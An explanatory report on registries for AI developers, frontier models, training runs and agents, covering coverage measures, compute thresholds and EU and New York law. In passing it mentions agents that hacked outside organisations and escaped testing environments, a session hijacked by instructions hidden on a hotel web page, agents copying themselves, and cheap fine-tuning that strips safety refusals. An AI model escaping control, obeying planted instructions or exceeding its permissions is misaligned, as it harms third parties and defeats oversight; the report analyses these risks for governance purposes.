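# Designing registries of AI models, training runs and agents that achieve coverage

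## What a registry is for and how its coverage is measured

A registry is an official or shared list of things or people, with an identifier and required information for each. Governments keep registries of land, companies, medicines, aircraft and voters, and the music industry keeps lists of who owns which song. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter on markets in which software acts for people, traces the practice to the fourth century BC, when the Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames to make its population easier to tax, and to Athens, where a man had to be on the roll of his father's village before he could own land or enforce a contract in court.

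AI registries are recent. They can list developers, frontier models (those among the most capable of their time), training runs (each a continuous use of computing power to produce or change a model) or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying and booking with some independence). Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about the leading models, and that a simple duty to register was the first step towards governing them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, developed the idea into a full design. Either scheme would be of little use if it omitted most of the models it should list, or if its entries were wrong.

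The registrant is the person or organisation that must file an entry and keep it correct. The operator runs the registry, and a relying party is anyone who looks up an entry before acting, such as a customer, bank, platform or regulator. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* will make large frontier developers the registrants and a state office the operator from 1 January 2027, and everyone else will have a published list to consult. The registrant does most of the work while the relying party gets most of the benefit, which partly explains why entries are missing.

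A registry operator records who is doing what, while a licensing authority decides who may do it, such as who may practise medicine or make a drug. McKernon and colleagues want AI registries to stay clear of licensing and mandatory safety standards because they think tests of AI safety are still too immature to enforce with confidence. Registration can still resemble licensing in its effects. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to use an unregistered model and would punish deceptive filings with de-registration, so a developer removed from the registry would lose its market, much as a doctor who loses a licence can no longer practise. But to register, the developer would have to disclose facts about the model, not show that it is safe.

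Two other things are also called registries. One is a product catalogue, which helps people choose, and nobody is required to be listed in it. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a catalogue of agents, modelled on the public libraries from which programmers download code, with ratings, benchmarks and audit badges to guide selection. Such a catalogue is still useful if it lists only half of the world's agents. The other is a developer's private store of its own model versions, which the research group Convergence Analysis says may often be what "model registry" refers to. MLflow's *Model Registry*, a typical example, records each version of a model and the experiment that produced it. Such a store may well supply the facts for an official entry, but outsiders cannot consult it.

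### Coverage and usable coverage

The in-scope population is everything the rules require to be on the registry, whether or not anyone has registered it. Coverage is the share of that population with an entry. Usable coverage is the share of the population with an accurate and current entry.

Take 100 models in scope. Developers file 60 of them. Of the 60 entries 54 are true, and of those 54 there are 45 still current when somebody looks them up. Coverage is 60% and usable coverage is 45%. The losses multiply:

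0.60 (filed) × 0.90 (true, if filed) × 0.83 (current, if true) = 0.45

This gives a rough guide to where effort is most useful. If the operator had every false filing corrected, usable coverage would rise from 45% to 50%. Keeping every true entry current would raise it to 54%. If 80 developers' models were filed instead of 60, with no improvement in quality, it would rise to 60%. Even perfect checking and updating of the original 60 entries could raise it only to 60%.

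An operator may instead prefer to publish the accuracy of its entries, which here is 45 out of 60, or 75%. It can estimate accuracy by checking a sample of its entries against the facts. Coverage is harder to measure because the operator needs a count, or more often an estimate, of the things missing from its registry.

British electoral registers show how far the measures can diverge. The Electoral Commission's *Report on the accuracy and completeness of the electoral registers* (2023) put the 2022 parliamentary register for Great Britain at 86% complete and 89% accurate. Completeness is close to usable coverage, since the Electoral Commission's *Major study shows changes are needed to help millions of people* defines it as the percentage of eligible people registered at their current address. If both percentages count the same correct entries, the register held about 97 names for every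 100 eligible people, so a count of names would have made it look nearly complete even though 14 of those 100 people were not correctly registered.

The completeness of Great Britain's electoral registers stayed between 82% and 86% from 2011 to 2023, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Modernising Electoral Registration* (2026). Young people, private renters and people who had recently moved were much less likely to be correctly registered. A registry's average coverage can be fairly high even when one part of the population is largely missing, and for AI it matters a good deal which part that is.

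### Where entries are lost

Fines do little to bring in registrants who do not know that they have a duty to register. Some do not know that they have an agent to register. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without the organisation's approval, and that directors are often unaware of it. They offer this as their understanding and cite no survey, but if it is even partly right, many agents have owners who cannot register them because they do not know the agents exist. Other owners know about their system but cannot tell whether it counts as an AI system. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of public lists of algorithms, notes that, according to the guidelines on the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, no exhaustive list of what falls inside or outside the definition is possible.

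Other registrants know they should file but don't. McKernon and colleagues name two motives: filing takes time, and an entry might lead to further regulation. In the example, ignorance and refusal together account for the 40 missing models, but the operator cannot tell from its own files how many are due to each. This is a problem because the two causes need very different remedies.

The 6 out of 60 are entries that were never true. A registrant can lie outright or mislead by how it arranges the facts. McKernon and colleagues would let developers register similar models together as a "family", with full details only for the most capable members. They foresee that this would give developers a reason to put every new model into one family so they could report less, so they would hold the whole family to the strictest requirement that any member triggers.

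The last 9 entries were once correct. An entry can go out of date without anyone being dishonest, because voters move house and the contact person at a developer changes jobs. A developer might also relax the security around an old model, or open it to new users, years after filing. McKernon and colleagues therefore want developers to confirm or correct each entry twice a year, even when they have no new model to report. They think quarterly updates would be too burdensome and yearly ones too slow for the pace of the field.

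### How much coverage is enough

Relying parties want different things from a registry. Three purposes recur in proposals for AI registries: finding the party responsible for a system, letting regulators see risky development, and letting strangers check whom they are dealing with.

Finding the responsible party is the least demanding purpose of a registry. When a company registers, it names an agent to accept legal papers, and a lawsuit against the company begins with serving that agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an AI incident, and a victim may not know whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call tying each AI action to some human being "thin" identification, and treat it as necessary for a court to hold anyone liable. The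 EU's database of high-risk AI systems seems to serve mainly this purpose; Convergence Analysis describes it as a contact directory.

When a registry is used to find a responsible person after an incident, each entry is useful even if other models are missing. A registry with 45% usable coverage leads to such a person in about 45 of every 100 incidents, though the true figure is probably lower because people who do not file may well cause more than their share. An entry can be mostly wrong and still be useful, provided that the name and telephone number are right.

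A registry used to oversee risky development needs nearly complete coverage of the dangerous models, but not of the rest. Suppose that 3 of the 100 models carry nearly all the danger. A registry that lists only the other 97 is almost worthless to a regulator, while one with just 5 entries is valuable if it includes those 3. For the dangerous models, the technical facts in the entry must be correct, as well as the address.

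A registry can fail at this purpose because its scope is too narrow. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki limited their registers of municipal algorithms to uncontentious bureaucratic uses and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A city could reach 100% coverage under such rules and still leave out the systems that most worry its residents.

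Hadfield and colleagues expect that most of those who comply with a registration requirement will be people who mean no harm. They count this in favour of registration, because it separates scrupulous developers from the rest and gives regulators reason to look more closely at any company that evades such a light requirement. The argument has some merit, but regulators need another source of information to find the evaders, since the registry lists only developers who filed. One such source could be a customer who asks a developer for evidence of registration, as Hadfield and colleagues propose.

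Checking a counterparty needs the highest coverage, because the checker has to be able to treat a missing entry as evidence of fraud. Suppose that 1,000 agents approach a bank, that 50 are fraudulent, and that none of the 50 has registered. If 60% of the 950 honest agents have an entry, 380 do not, and an agent without an entry has about a 12% chance of being fraudulent (50 out of 430). That is higher than the 5% for agents in general, but a bank that refused every agent without an entry would turn away 380 honest agents to stop 50 fraudulent ones. If 98% of the honest agents have an entry, only 19 lack one, and the chance rises to 72% (50 out of 69), which makes refusal a sensible rule.

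This makes it reasonable for Chan and colleagues to recommend that AI systems without an identifier still get access to online services, perhaps at a slower rate, while identifiers are new and rare. It also makes a registry for strangers hard to start, because relying parties have little reason to consult it until most honest registrants have joined.

The calculation assumed that frauds cannot get an entry. If they can, the presence of an entry means little too. Arruñada (2014) builds the theory in *Registries* on this point. Land and company registries let people trade safely with strangers because buyers can trust the register instead of investigating the seller. In many countries, the law protects a buyer who relied on the register even against an owner who never registered. Because people rely so heavily on each entry, a false one can do more harm than a missing one. Arruñada finds that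 many reforms made registries "speedy but useless" by pursuing quantity and speed at the expense of quality. Rich countries have had problems too. In the autumn of 2010, the main US mortgage lenders all but stopped foreclosing on defaulters after lawsuits alleged that they had registered mortgage transactions improperly and so had no legal right to foreclose.

### Why AI is hard to list

AI models and agents have neither the fixed location of a house nor the tail number that an aircraft keeps for years. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who has the file can copy it. McKernon and colleagues point out that once a developer has published the weights, there is no single point of access at which to cut users off. The developer's one registry entry may then stand for any number of copies held by people the developer cannot identify.

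Developers also change models by training them further on new data and connecting them to new tools, then release them again under similar names. OpenAI first described GPT-3 as a family of 8 models, and by 2024 at least 50 models could be grouped under that name. A registry's rules determine whether these count as one entry or as separate entries, and that choice affects the coverage figure.

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before public deployment, but no earlier. This spares developers from filing every experiment; only some of the GPT-3 models, for example, ever reached the public. They accept that a model can do harm before deployment, through loss of control in testing or theft of the weights. Under their rule, a registry could have full coverage and still omit the most capable model in existence, if its developer used it only in-house.

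It is unclear even how to count agents. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for instances, an instance being roughly one chat session with one user, and on their definition regenerating an answer creates a new instance. Arbel and colleagues cite a commercial model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. They also imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and calls in smaller agents from another company, which no longer exist when the police ask about them three months later. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. That would help the police, but it would not settle how many agents there are. If the owner had registered only the original assistant, coverage of the assistant and its copies would be 100% counting them as one agent, but under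 6% counting them as eighteen.

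## Registering developers, frontier models and training runs

The developers of frontier models are much easier to count than agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten. A registry's designers must still decide whether each entry describes a company, a training run or a model.

Suppose a developer completes one very large training run, releases five models based on the result over the following year, and keeps a sixth for its own staff. A registry of companies would hold one entry for the developer, with an address and perhaps the owners' names, and a regulator would not learn from it that the sixth model exists. A registry of training runs would also hold one entry. The developer could file it before any of the six models existed, which would give regulators early warning,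 but the entry would contain little about what the models can do. A registry of models would hold five or six entries, depending on whether the rules cover models used only internally, and a customer could look up a particular product.

### The case for listing companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies. In their illustrative wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They discuss regulation in general and do not propose a registry, but the same test could define who must register.

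Much of their case rests on the faults of the usual alternative, selecting models by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A 2024 California bill set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. No research showed that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

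Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often need a stand-in of this kind, but they argue that training computation soon became a poor one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which owed its strength largely to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to the extra computation it used to work through a question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

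Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that companies change more slowly than their products. A failure elsewhere in a bank's business can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually stays as safe as it was. US law therefore regulates many financial firms as institutions but approves drugs one by one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Some of the risks they list come from how a developer runs its business rather than from any model. For example, a developer might guard a valuable algorithm carelessly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Other risks come from models working together, such as a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

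A law that regulates companies also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers change their models so often that a duty attached to each "new model" invites a dispute at every release about whether it applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and report big decisions between those reports, whatever it calls them.

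A developer could try to spread its spending among subsidiaries so that none passes $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long had ways of treating connected companies as one, and that this would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to how the law should deal with developers well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them.

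The gap is a particular problem for a registry because the biggest developers are already well known. A list of their names could reach 100% coverage within a week and give regulators almost no new information. The value of a company registry depends on what each company has to file.

### The case for listing models

A customer usually wants to know about a particular model, and a registry of companies cannot help with that. If somebody has downloaded or stolen a model's weights, the developer's address is also little help in judging what the copy can do, but a registry entry listing the model's size, training and test results would still apply to it. McKernon and colleagues add that if a government later wants a rule for models with a certain dangerous capability, it can use a model registry to see which models the rule would affect.

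In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues made the first detailed call for such a registry. Their brief proposal was that developers file a description of each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the weights and data files. Filings would be confidential, unlike those in the public database that the draft EU AI Act then envisaged. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. They set the threshold for registration near or slightly above GPT-4's size and capabilities.

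A year later McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among them, filled in the design. An entry would cover:

- the developing organisation, and whether the model is open-source
- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the computation spent on training, retraining and post-training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the architecture and hardware, in general terms
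- the security around key components
- the developer's own evaluations, with their results
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release

The form is long, but a competent developer already knows most of what goes in it. McKernon and colleagues hold that the registry should, as a principle, collect existing information and require little new work. The twice-yearly updates, the model families and the filing before public deployment all follow from this principle. A family can have several "most capable" members, one for each measurable dimension, so a developer with one model that is best at coding and another that is best at biology would maintain two full entries.

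Both proposals set the threshold relative to the models that existed at a particular date. Hadfield and colleagues chose a threshold just above the best model of 2023, and McKernon and colleagues wanted one above everything deployed before September 2024 but low enough to cover the next generation. Models have improved so much since then that either threshold, if never updated, would now cover many models far behind the frontier. For a regulator who wants to find a few dangerous models, this is a smaller problem than a threshold set too high, though it creates more filings to check and gives more developers a reason to resent the registry.

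Older registries show that a government can register both companies and their products. McKernon and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device makers to register their establishments and list their devices. An AI registry could likewise keep one record of each developer's address and owners, and link an entry for each model to that record.

### Measuring a training run

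Training runs matter mostly as the trigger for some other entry. The EU and New York both use training computation to decide which models are in scope, so a developer has to be able to work it out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a developer with 20,000 of these chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 12 days and New York's threshold of 10^26 in about 117 days.

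The other method starts from the model. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer chooses both numbers before it starts, and has to reserve the chips, so it can usually tell in advance that it will cross a line.

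Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, a failed experiment, or a run restarted halfway. They worry that US states will answer differently, so that the same model is covered in one state but not in another, and that developers will count computation in ways that keep them just below the threshold.

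The Commission has answered several of these questions for the EU. A developer that generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it merges existing models, it must count the computation used to train each one. It does not have to count safety testing, or exploratory research whose only product is "lessons learnt by humans". That wording leaves open whether a developer must count research whose lessons are learnt only by an AI system.

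Providers' estimates must be accurate to within 30%. This margin is reasonable for a figure calculated before training, but it means an estimate near the EU threshold can't settle whether the model will cross it. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may use anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, and the top of that range is over the threshold. The Commission therefore expects developers who start below the threshold to keep tracking their compute use for the rest of the model's life.

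### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to inform the US federal government about models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through it.

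In the EU, each entry covers a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based.

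According to the guidelines, providers should estimate their computation before they begin the large pre-training run that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. The Act refers to models, but its unit is in effect the large training run together with everything the developer makes from it. This is convenient for filing, but one notification can cover a series of releases with very different abilities. That is a problem if, as Ball and Ramakrishnan believe, much of a model's capability now comes from work done after pre-training.

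In its notification, the provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it reached that figure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a contact e-mail address. The provider may also argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list appears to be public as of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began.

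When a list appears, it could be long. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. The Commission now says the threshold is under review. The list could also lawfully omit some models until 2 August 2027, the compliance deadline for providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission has started to use its powers over newer models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

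New York registers companies under its RAISE Act. The act became law on 19 December 2025, and the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Section 1428 bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

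The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, its addresses, three contacts and its owners. A private company must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more. Few listed companies have such a holder, so a developer that goes public may well no longer have to name any owners.

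A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model transfers or any reported fact changes materially. Addresses and shareholders change more slowly than facts about a model, for which two years would be far too long. The published list of developers will omit their contacts. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state planned to start requiring registration in November 2026 and to begin enforcing the Act in January.

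The word "large" excludes some developers. *New York's RAISE Act* (Mondaq), written before the amendment, explains that the original text applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. Legislators had agreed to replace the spending test with a $500 million revenue test, to match California's law.

### Four difficult cases

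The schemes differ most outside the usual case of a large company selling its best model to the public. The table shows whether each scheme would produce an entry in four less usual cases. It leaves out the US framework of June 2026, which is voluntary and so doesn't guarantee an entry in any of them.

| Scheme | Strong model used only in-house | Run above 10^26 FLOP by a developer with revenue below $500 million | Distilled model below the threshold | Open-weight model altered abroad |
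|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | Apparently yes | Yes | Only if capability alone can qualify it | Yes, before anyone in the country uses it |
| McKernon and colleagues | No | Yes, before deployment | Perhaps, as part of a family | Yes, before deployment in the country |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Company only | Only if it spends over $1 billion | Company only, if it spends over $1 billion | Company only, if it spends over $1 billion |
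| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Depends on the use | Yes, if for the EU market | Only if the Commission designates it | Usually not as a separate model |
| New York | Company only | No | Company only, if large | Company only, if large and active in the state |

In-house models matter most for oversight, since developers often have stronger models than those they sell, but EU law is least clear about them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that runs its customer service on an unreleased model therefore probably has to notify, while one that uses the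 same model only for research probably does not. Whether a developer must notify before training thus depends on its plans for the model, which can change and which outsiders cannot observe.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, a model that no one was required to register could cause harm outside the laboratory.

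New York's ban applies to developing a model as well as deploying one, so a large developer with an in-house model must file if any of the development work takes place in the state. The published list would show the company but not the model. Large developers must also send the office quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, as Spangler notes, which may alert it to some in-house models. Under Section 1428, the statement must contain all the information the office requires. This seems to allow the office, without a new law, to ask each developer for a list of its models, released or not, much as makers of medical devices list their products.

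A developer with little revenue can still afford a very large training run, because investors pay for it. Passing 10^26 FLOP on the hardware described above takes about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost about $112 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A well-funded start-up with hardly any customers could afford that, and would have met New York's original spending test. Under a revenue test it does not have to file, even if its model is as dangerous as those of the companies on the list.

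Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York requires every frontier developer, large or not, to publish a transparency report on its own website when it deploys a new frontier model. The report includes the release date and a way to contact the developer. But people can look for the website only if they already know the developer exists, and a registry is supposed to solve that problem. The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, though filling in a form about addresses and shareholders costs very little compared with a training run of this size. It would make more sense to require the form of every developer above 10^26 operations and keep the revenue test for the heavier duties.

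Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU threshold, and the EU guidelines explicitly exclude the computation used to train its teacher. The student's developer must count the computation used to generate any non-public training data, but it has no reliable way to know that amount if it bought the data from a rival's model.

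When a provider distils its own model, the smaller model is arguably part of the larger one's lifecycle and covered by the same notification. A student trained by another company is harder to place. If it matches the most advanced models, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. But somebody has to notice the model first, because under the guidelines only the computation thresholds trigger a notification. As originally signed, New York's Act covered distilled models if the computation for them cost more than $5 million. Summaries of the amended Act define a frontier model only by the 10^26 threshold, so the clause on distillation seems to have been removed. A capability threshold like the one Hadfield and colleagues mention could catch these models, but developers would have to test a model to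 know whether to register it, and some would prefer not to test.

A registry needs a rule for who should file when someone abroad alters an open-weight model. Under the EU's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training computation. For an original trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original posed systemic risk, the altered version is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must send its own notification.

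If the modifier of a model with systemic risk doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it should use one third of the general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, this is a fifth of the threshold calculated from the original figure, so a modifier is more likely to have to file if the original developer keeps that figure secret.

The Commission says that few modifications may currently reach one third of the original training computation. Someone who used a thousandth of that computation to train away a model's safety refusals would be far below the indicator, though the change might matter more than a large amount of extra training in Portuguese. Several modifiers can also stay below it while changing a model substantially between them. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original computation, the final model has had almost twice the training of the original,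 but none of the three has passed one third. The indicator does not bind a court, and the Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed the risk, but it would first have to learn of the modification.

A modifier's location matters less in EU law than one might expect. If a company outside the EU supplies a model to another non-EU company, which builds it into a product and sells that in Europe, the guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market. The supplier of the model is the provider unless it clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the company selling the product is the provider. So someone is nearly always answerable for a model that reaches European users through a product. If the modification was below one third, though, the answerable company may be the original developer, whose notification describes the model as it was before the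 change.

New York has less power over someone abroad who modifies a model. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The Act's definition of a frontier model also counts the computation used for the original training, so a modified version of a very large open model may itself be a frontier model. Even then, the modifier would have to file only if it were a large developer. The penalty clause is worded more broadly and covers "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure. It is unclear from the section's wording whether that could include a New York business running a foreign company's modified model on its own computers.

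## Registering AI agents

A company can connect someone else's model to tools, write instructions for it, and sell the result as a very capable agent without training any model. Laws on frontier models may put no duty on that company. A registry of agents therefore needs its own rule about what an entry describes. An entry could describe the product, one organisation's deployment of it, a single running instance, or the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for).

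### How the number of entries grows

Suppose a software company sells an agent that books flights and hotels. Four hundred travel websites install it, each with its own instructions and payment limits. The websites have 100,000 customers in total, and each customer starts two sessions a week.

| What an entry describes | Entries in a year | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | Who built the agent, and its known faults |
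| Deployment | 400 | Which website ran it, and with what limits |
| Principal | 100,000 | On whose behalf it acted |
| Instance | 10.4 million | Which session acted, and on what instructions |

The last figure assumes one agent per session. If that agent starts five helpers, and each helper needs an entry, the total is 62.4 million. The total also depends on what counts as an agent. Blycha and colleagues' definition includes any copy that an agent makes of itself and any system of several agents acting together. Under that definition, an agent with five helpers counts as six agents, or seven if the group gets an entry too. Arbel and colleagues add that a "single" agent often consists of multiple instances running on several models, so a registry can't simply link each agent to one model.

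The number of principals grows much more slowly than the number of products, deployments or instances. If a thousand such products became equally popular with the same 100,000 people, a registry would need 1,000 entries for products, 400,000 for deployments and 10.4 billion a year for instances, but still only 100,000 for principals. A registry operator can also get a rough upper limit on the number of principals from the census and the company register, while nobody has a comparable count of instances.

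An entry for the principal may not be enough to settle who is at fault, though. Suppose one session books forty unwanted hotel rooms. The software company may have built an agent that misreads dates, or the website's operator may have failed to set a payment limit. The customer may have asked for forty rooms, then regretted it. Or an outsider may have hijacked that one session with instructions hidden on a hotel's web page. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the instance. With only the principal's name, the hotel would bill the customer in all four cases.

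People cannot file millions of entries by hand, so software has to create entries for instances automatically. This helps coverage, which then depends on a few decisions by large companies. If the companies that run 90% of sessions switched on automatic filing, coverage could go from nothing to 90% in a day. The other 10% would be much harder to register, since it would probably include many agents that people run on their own computers.

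### Identifiers for instances

Chan and colleagues worked out what an entry for an instance might contain. Their ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which can be random or encode a fact such as when the instance started. The attributes are any information that might help someone deal with the instance. They can cover its past behaviour (such as earlier incidents), its properties (such as test results), its context (including its instructions and memory) and its relationships with other instances.

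A hotel that received a booking from the agent might see the name of the website, the version of the agent and a link to incidents involving that version. Most of this information is the same for every session on the website, so the website would have to write it only once. The information need not include the customer's name. Chan and colleagues think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company uses an AI system to interact with critical infrastructure.

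Recording how agents are related matters most when agents create other agents. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and it creates a descendant for each target. If each descendant's ID links to its ancestor, an investigator who finds one descendant can trace the whole campaign to its source.

An instance's incident record is less useful for now, because a ten-minute session has hardly any history. Chan and colleagues expect such records to matter more for agents that persist for a long time. But they define an instance as a chat session, which ignores memory, and give a more general definition in an appendix. Under the chat-session definition, an assistant that remembers its user through 300 sessions would have 300 identifiers, and its history would be scattered among them unless somebody linked them.

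The natural issuer of the ID is the deployer, which Chan and colleagues use to mean the organisation that runs the system for users. There may be more than one deployer. Chan and colleagues mention chains in which one company runs a system for another, which modifies it and serves it to users, but they leave these for future work. The booking agent comes from such a chain if the software company runs it and the websites adapt it. The software company knows which version ran and the website knows who the customer was, so whichever issues the ID will need information from the other.

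An agent that someone runs on a home computer or a rented server has no separate deployer. Its user could still write an ID for it, but a bank would have little reason to trust the information in that ID.

The service that receives the ID has to check it for three kinds of fraud. An attacker could alter the ID on its way to the hotel, but ordinary web encryption protects against this. An attacker could also write a false ID in the website's name. A digital signature protects against that, as long as the hotel can find out whose signature it is, perhaps from a trusted third party. Finally, an attacker could copy a genuine ID from an honest session and attach it to another agent. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to the agent's output, using methods that already bind statements of origin to digital content.

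Many familiar identifiers lack protection against impersonation. ORCID gives each researcher a number, but there is no reliable way to verify that a number belongs to the person presenting it. This does little harm in a list of publications, but an agent that could use another agent's number as easily could spend money under a false name.

Even a perfect signature proves only who made a statement. The hotel still has to trust the website that made it.

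Chan and colleagues would let the issuer hide some attributes from some readers. A hotel might learn that an agent's instructions contain no attempt to defeat its safety training, without seeing the private details in those instructions. A government might see the user's name when the hotel could not. This limits who first receives the information, but they concede that it may be hard to stop anyone who has obtained a name from passing it on.

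IDs can also remain accessible after an instance has stopped, which would help police who arrive three months later. Chan and colleagues mention storage as one limit, but bare entries need little of it. At 2 kilobytes each, entries for the booking agent's 10.4 million instances would take up about 21 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Records that included every session's instructions and memory might be a thousand times larger.

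Chan and colleagues suggest that the incentive to use IDs would come mainly from the services that agents use. A website could slow down agents that show no ID, let agents with one skip the puzzles that keep out automated visitors, and use the ID to trace any abuse. They take some encouragement from HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. It became the norm without central enforcement, because people came to see its security benefits and because browser makers, search engine companies and other organisations promoted it.

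These incentives would work better on some users than on others. A slower connection would hinder a spammer who wants to send a million messages but barely affect someone who wants to make one fraudulent payment. Honest, busy agents also gain the most from showing an ID, so coverage may stay low among the agents that a bank most wants to identify.

A sensible compromise would be to register deployments officially and leave the records of instances with the deployers. Countries similarly register cars but not every journey. In the example, the operator would have 400 entries to check instead of 10.4 million, and each instance's identifier could begin with the registry number of its deployment. The deployer would have to keep its records for a fixed period, as financial institutions already must. An investigator would need the deployer's co-operation, or a court order, to see what happened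 in a particular session.

### Tiers, and what a record cannot do

Another way to keep the number of entries down is to require more of powerful agents than of harmless ones. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed tiered registration modelled on company law. In many countries, a person can start trading alone with few formalities, while a limited company has to name its directors, and a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose much more.

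A scheme of this kind for agents might require no entry for an agent that only reads web pages, a named principal for one that spends small sums, and fuller details, perhaps with proof of insurance, for one that signs contracts. The registry's operator could then concentrate on the upper tiers, where a missing entry matters most.

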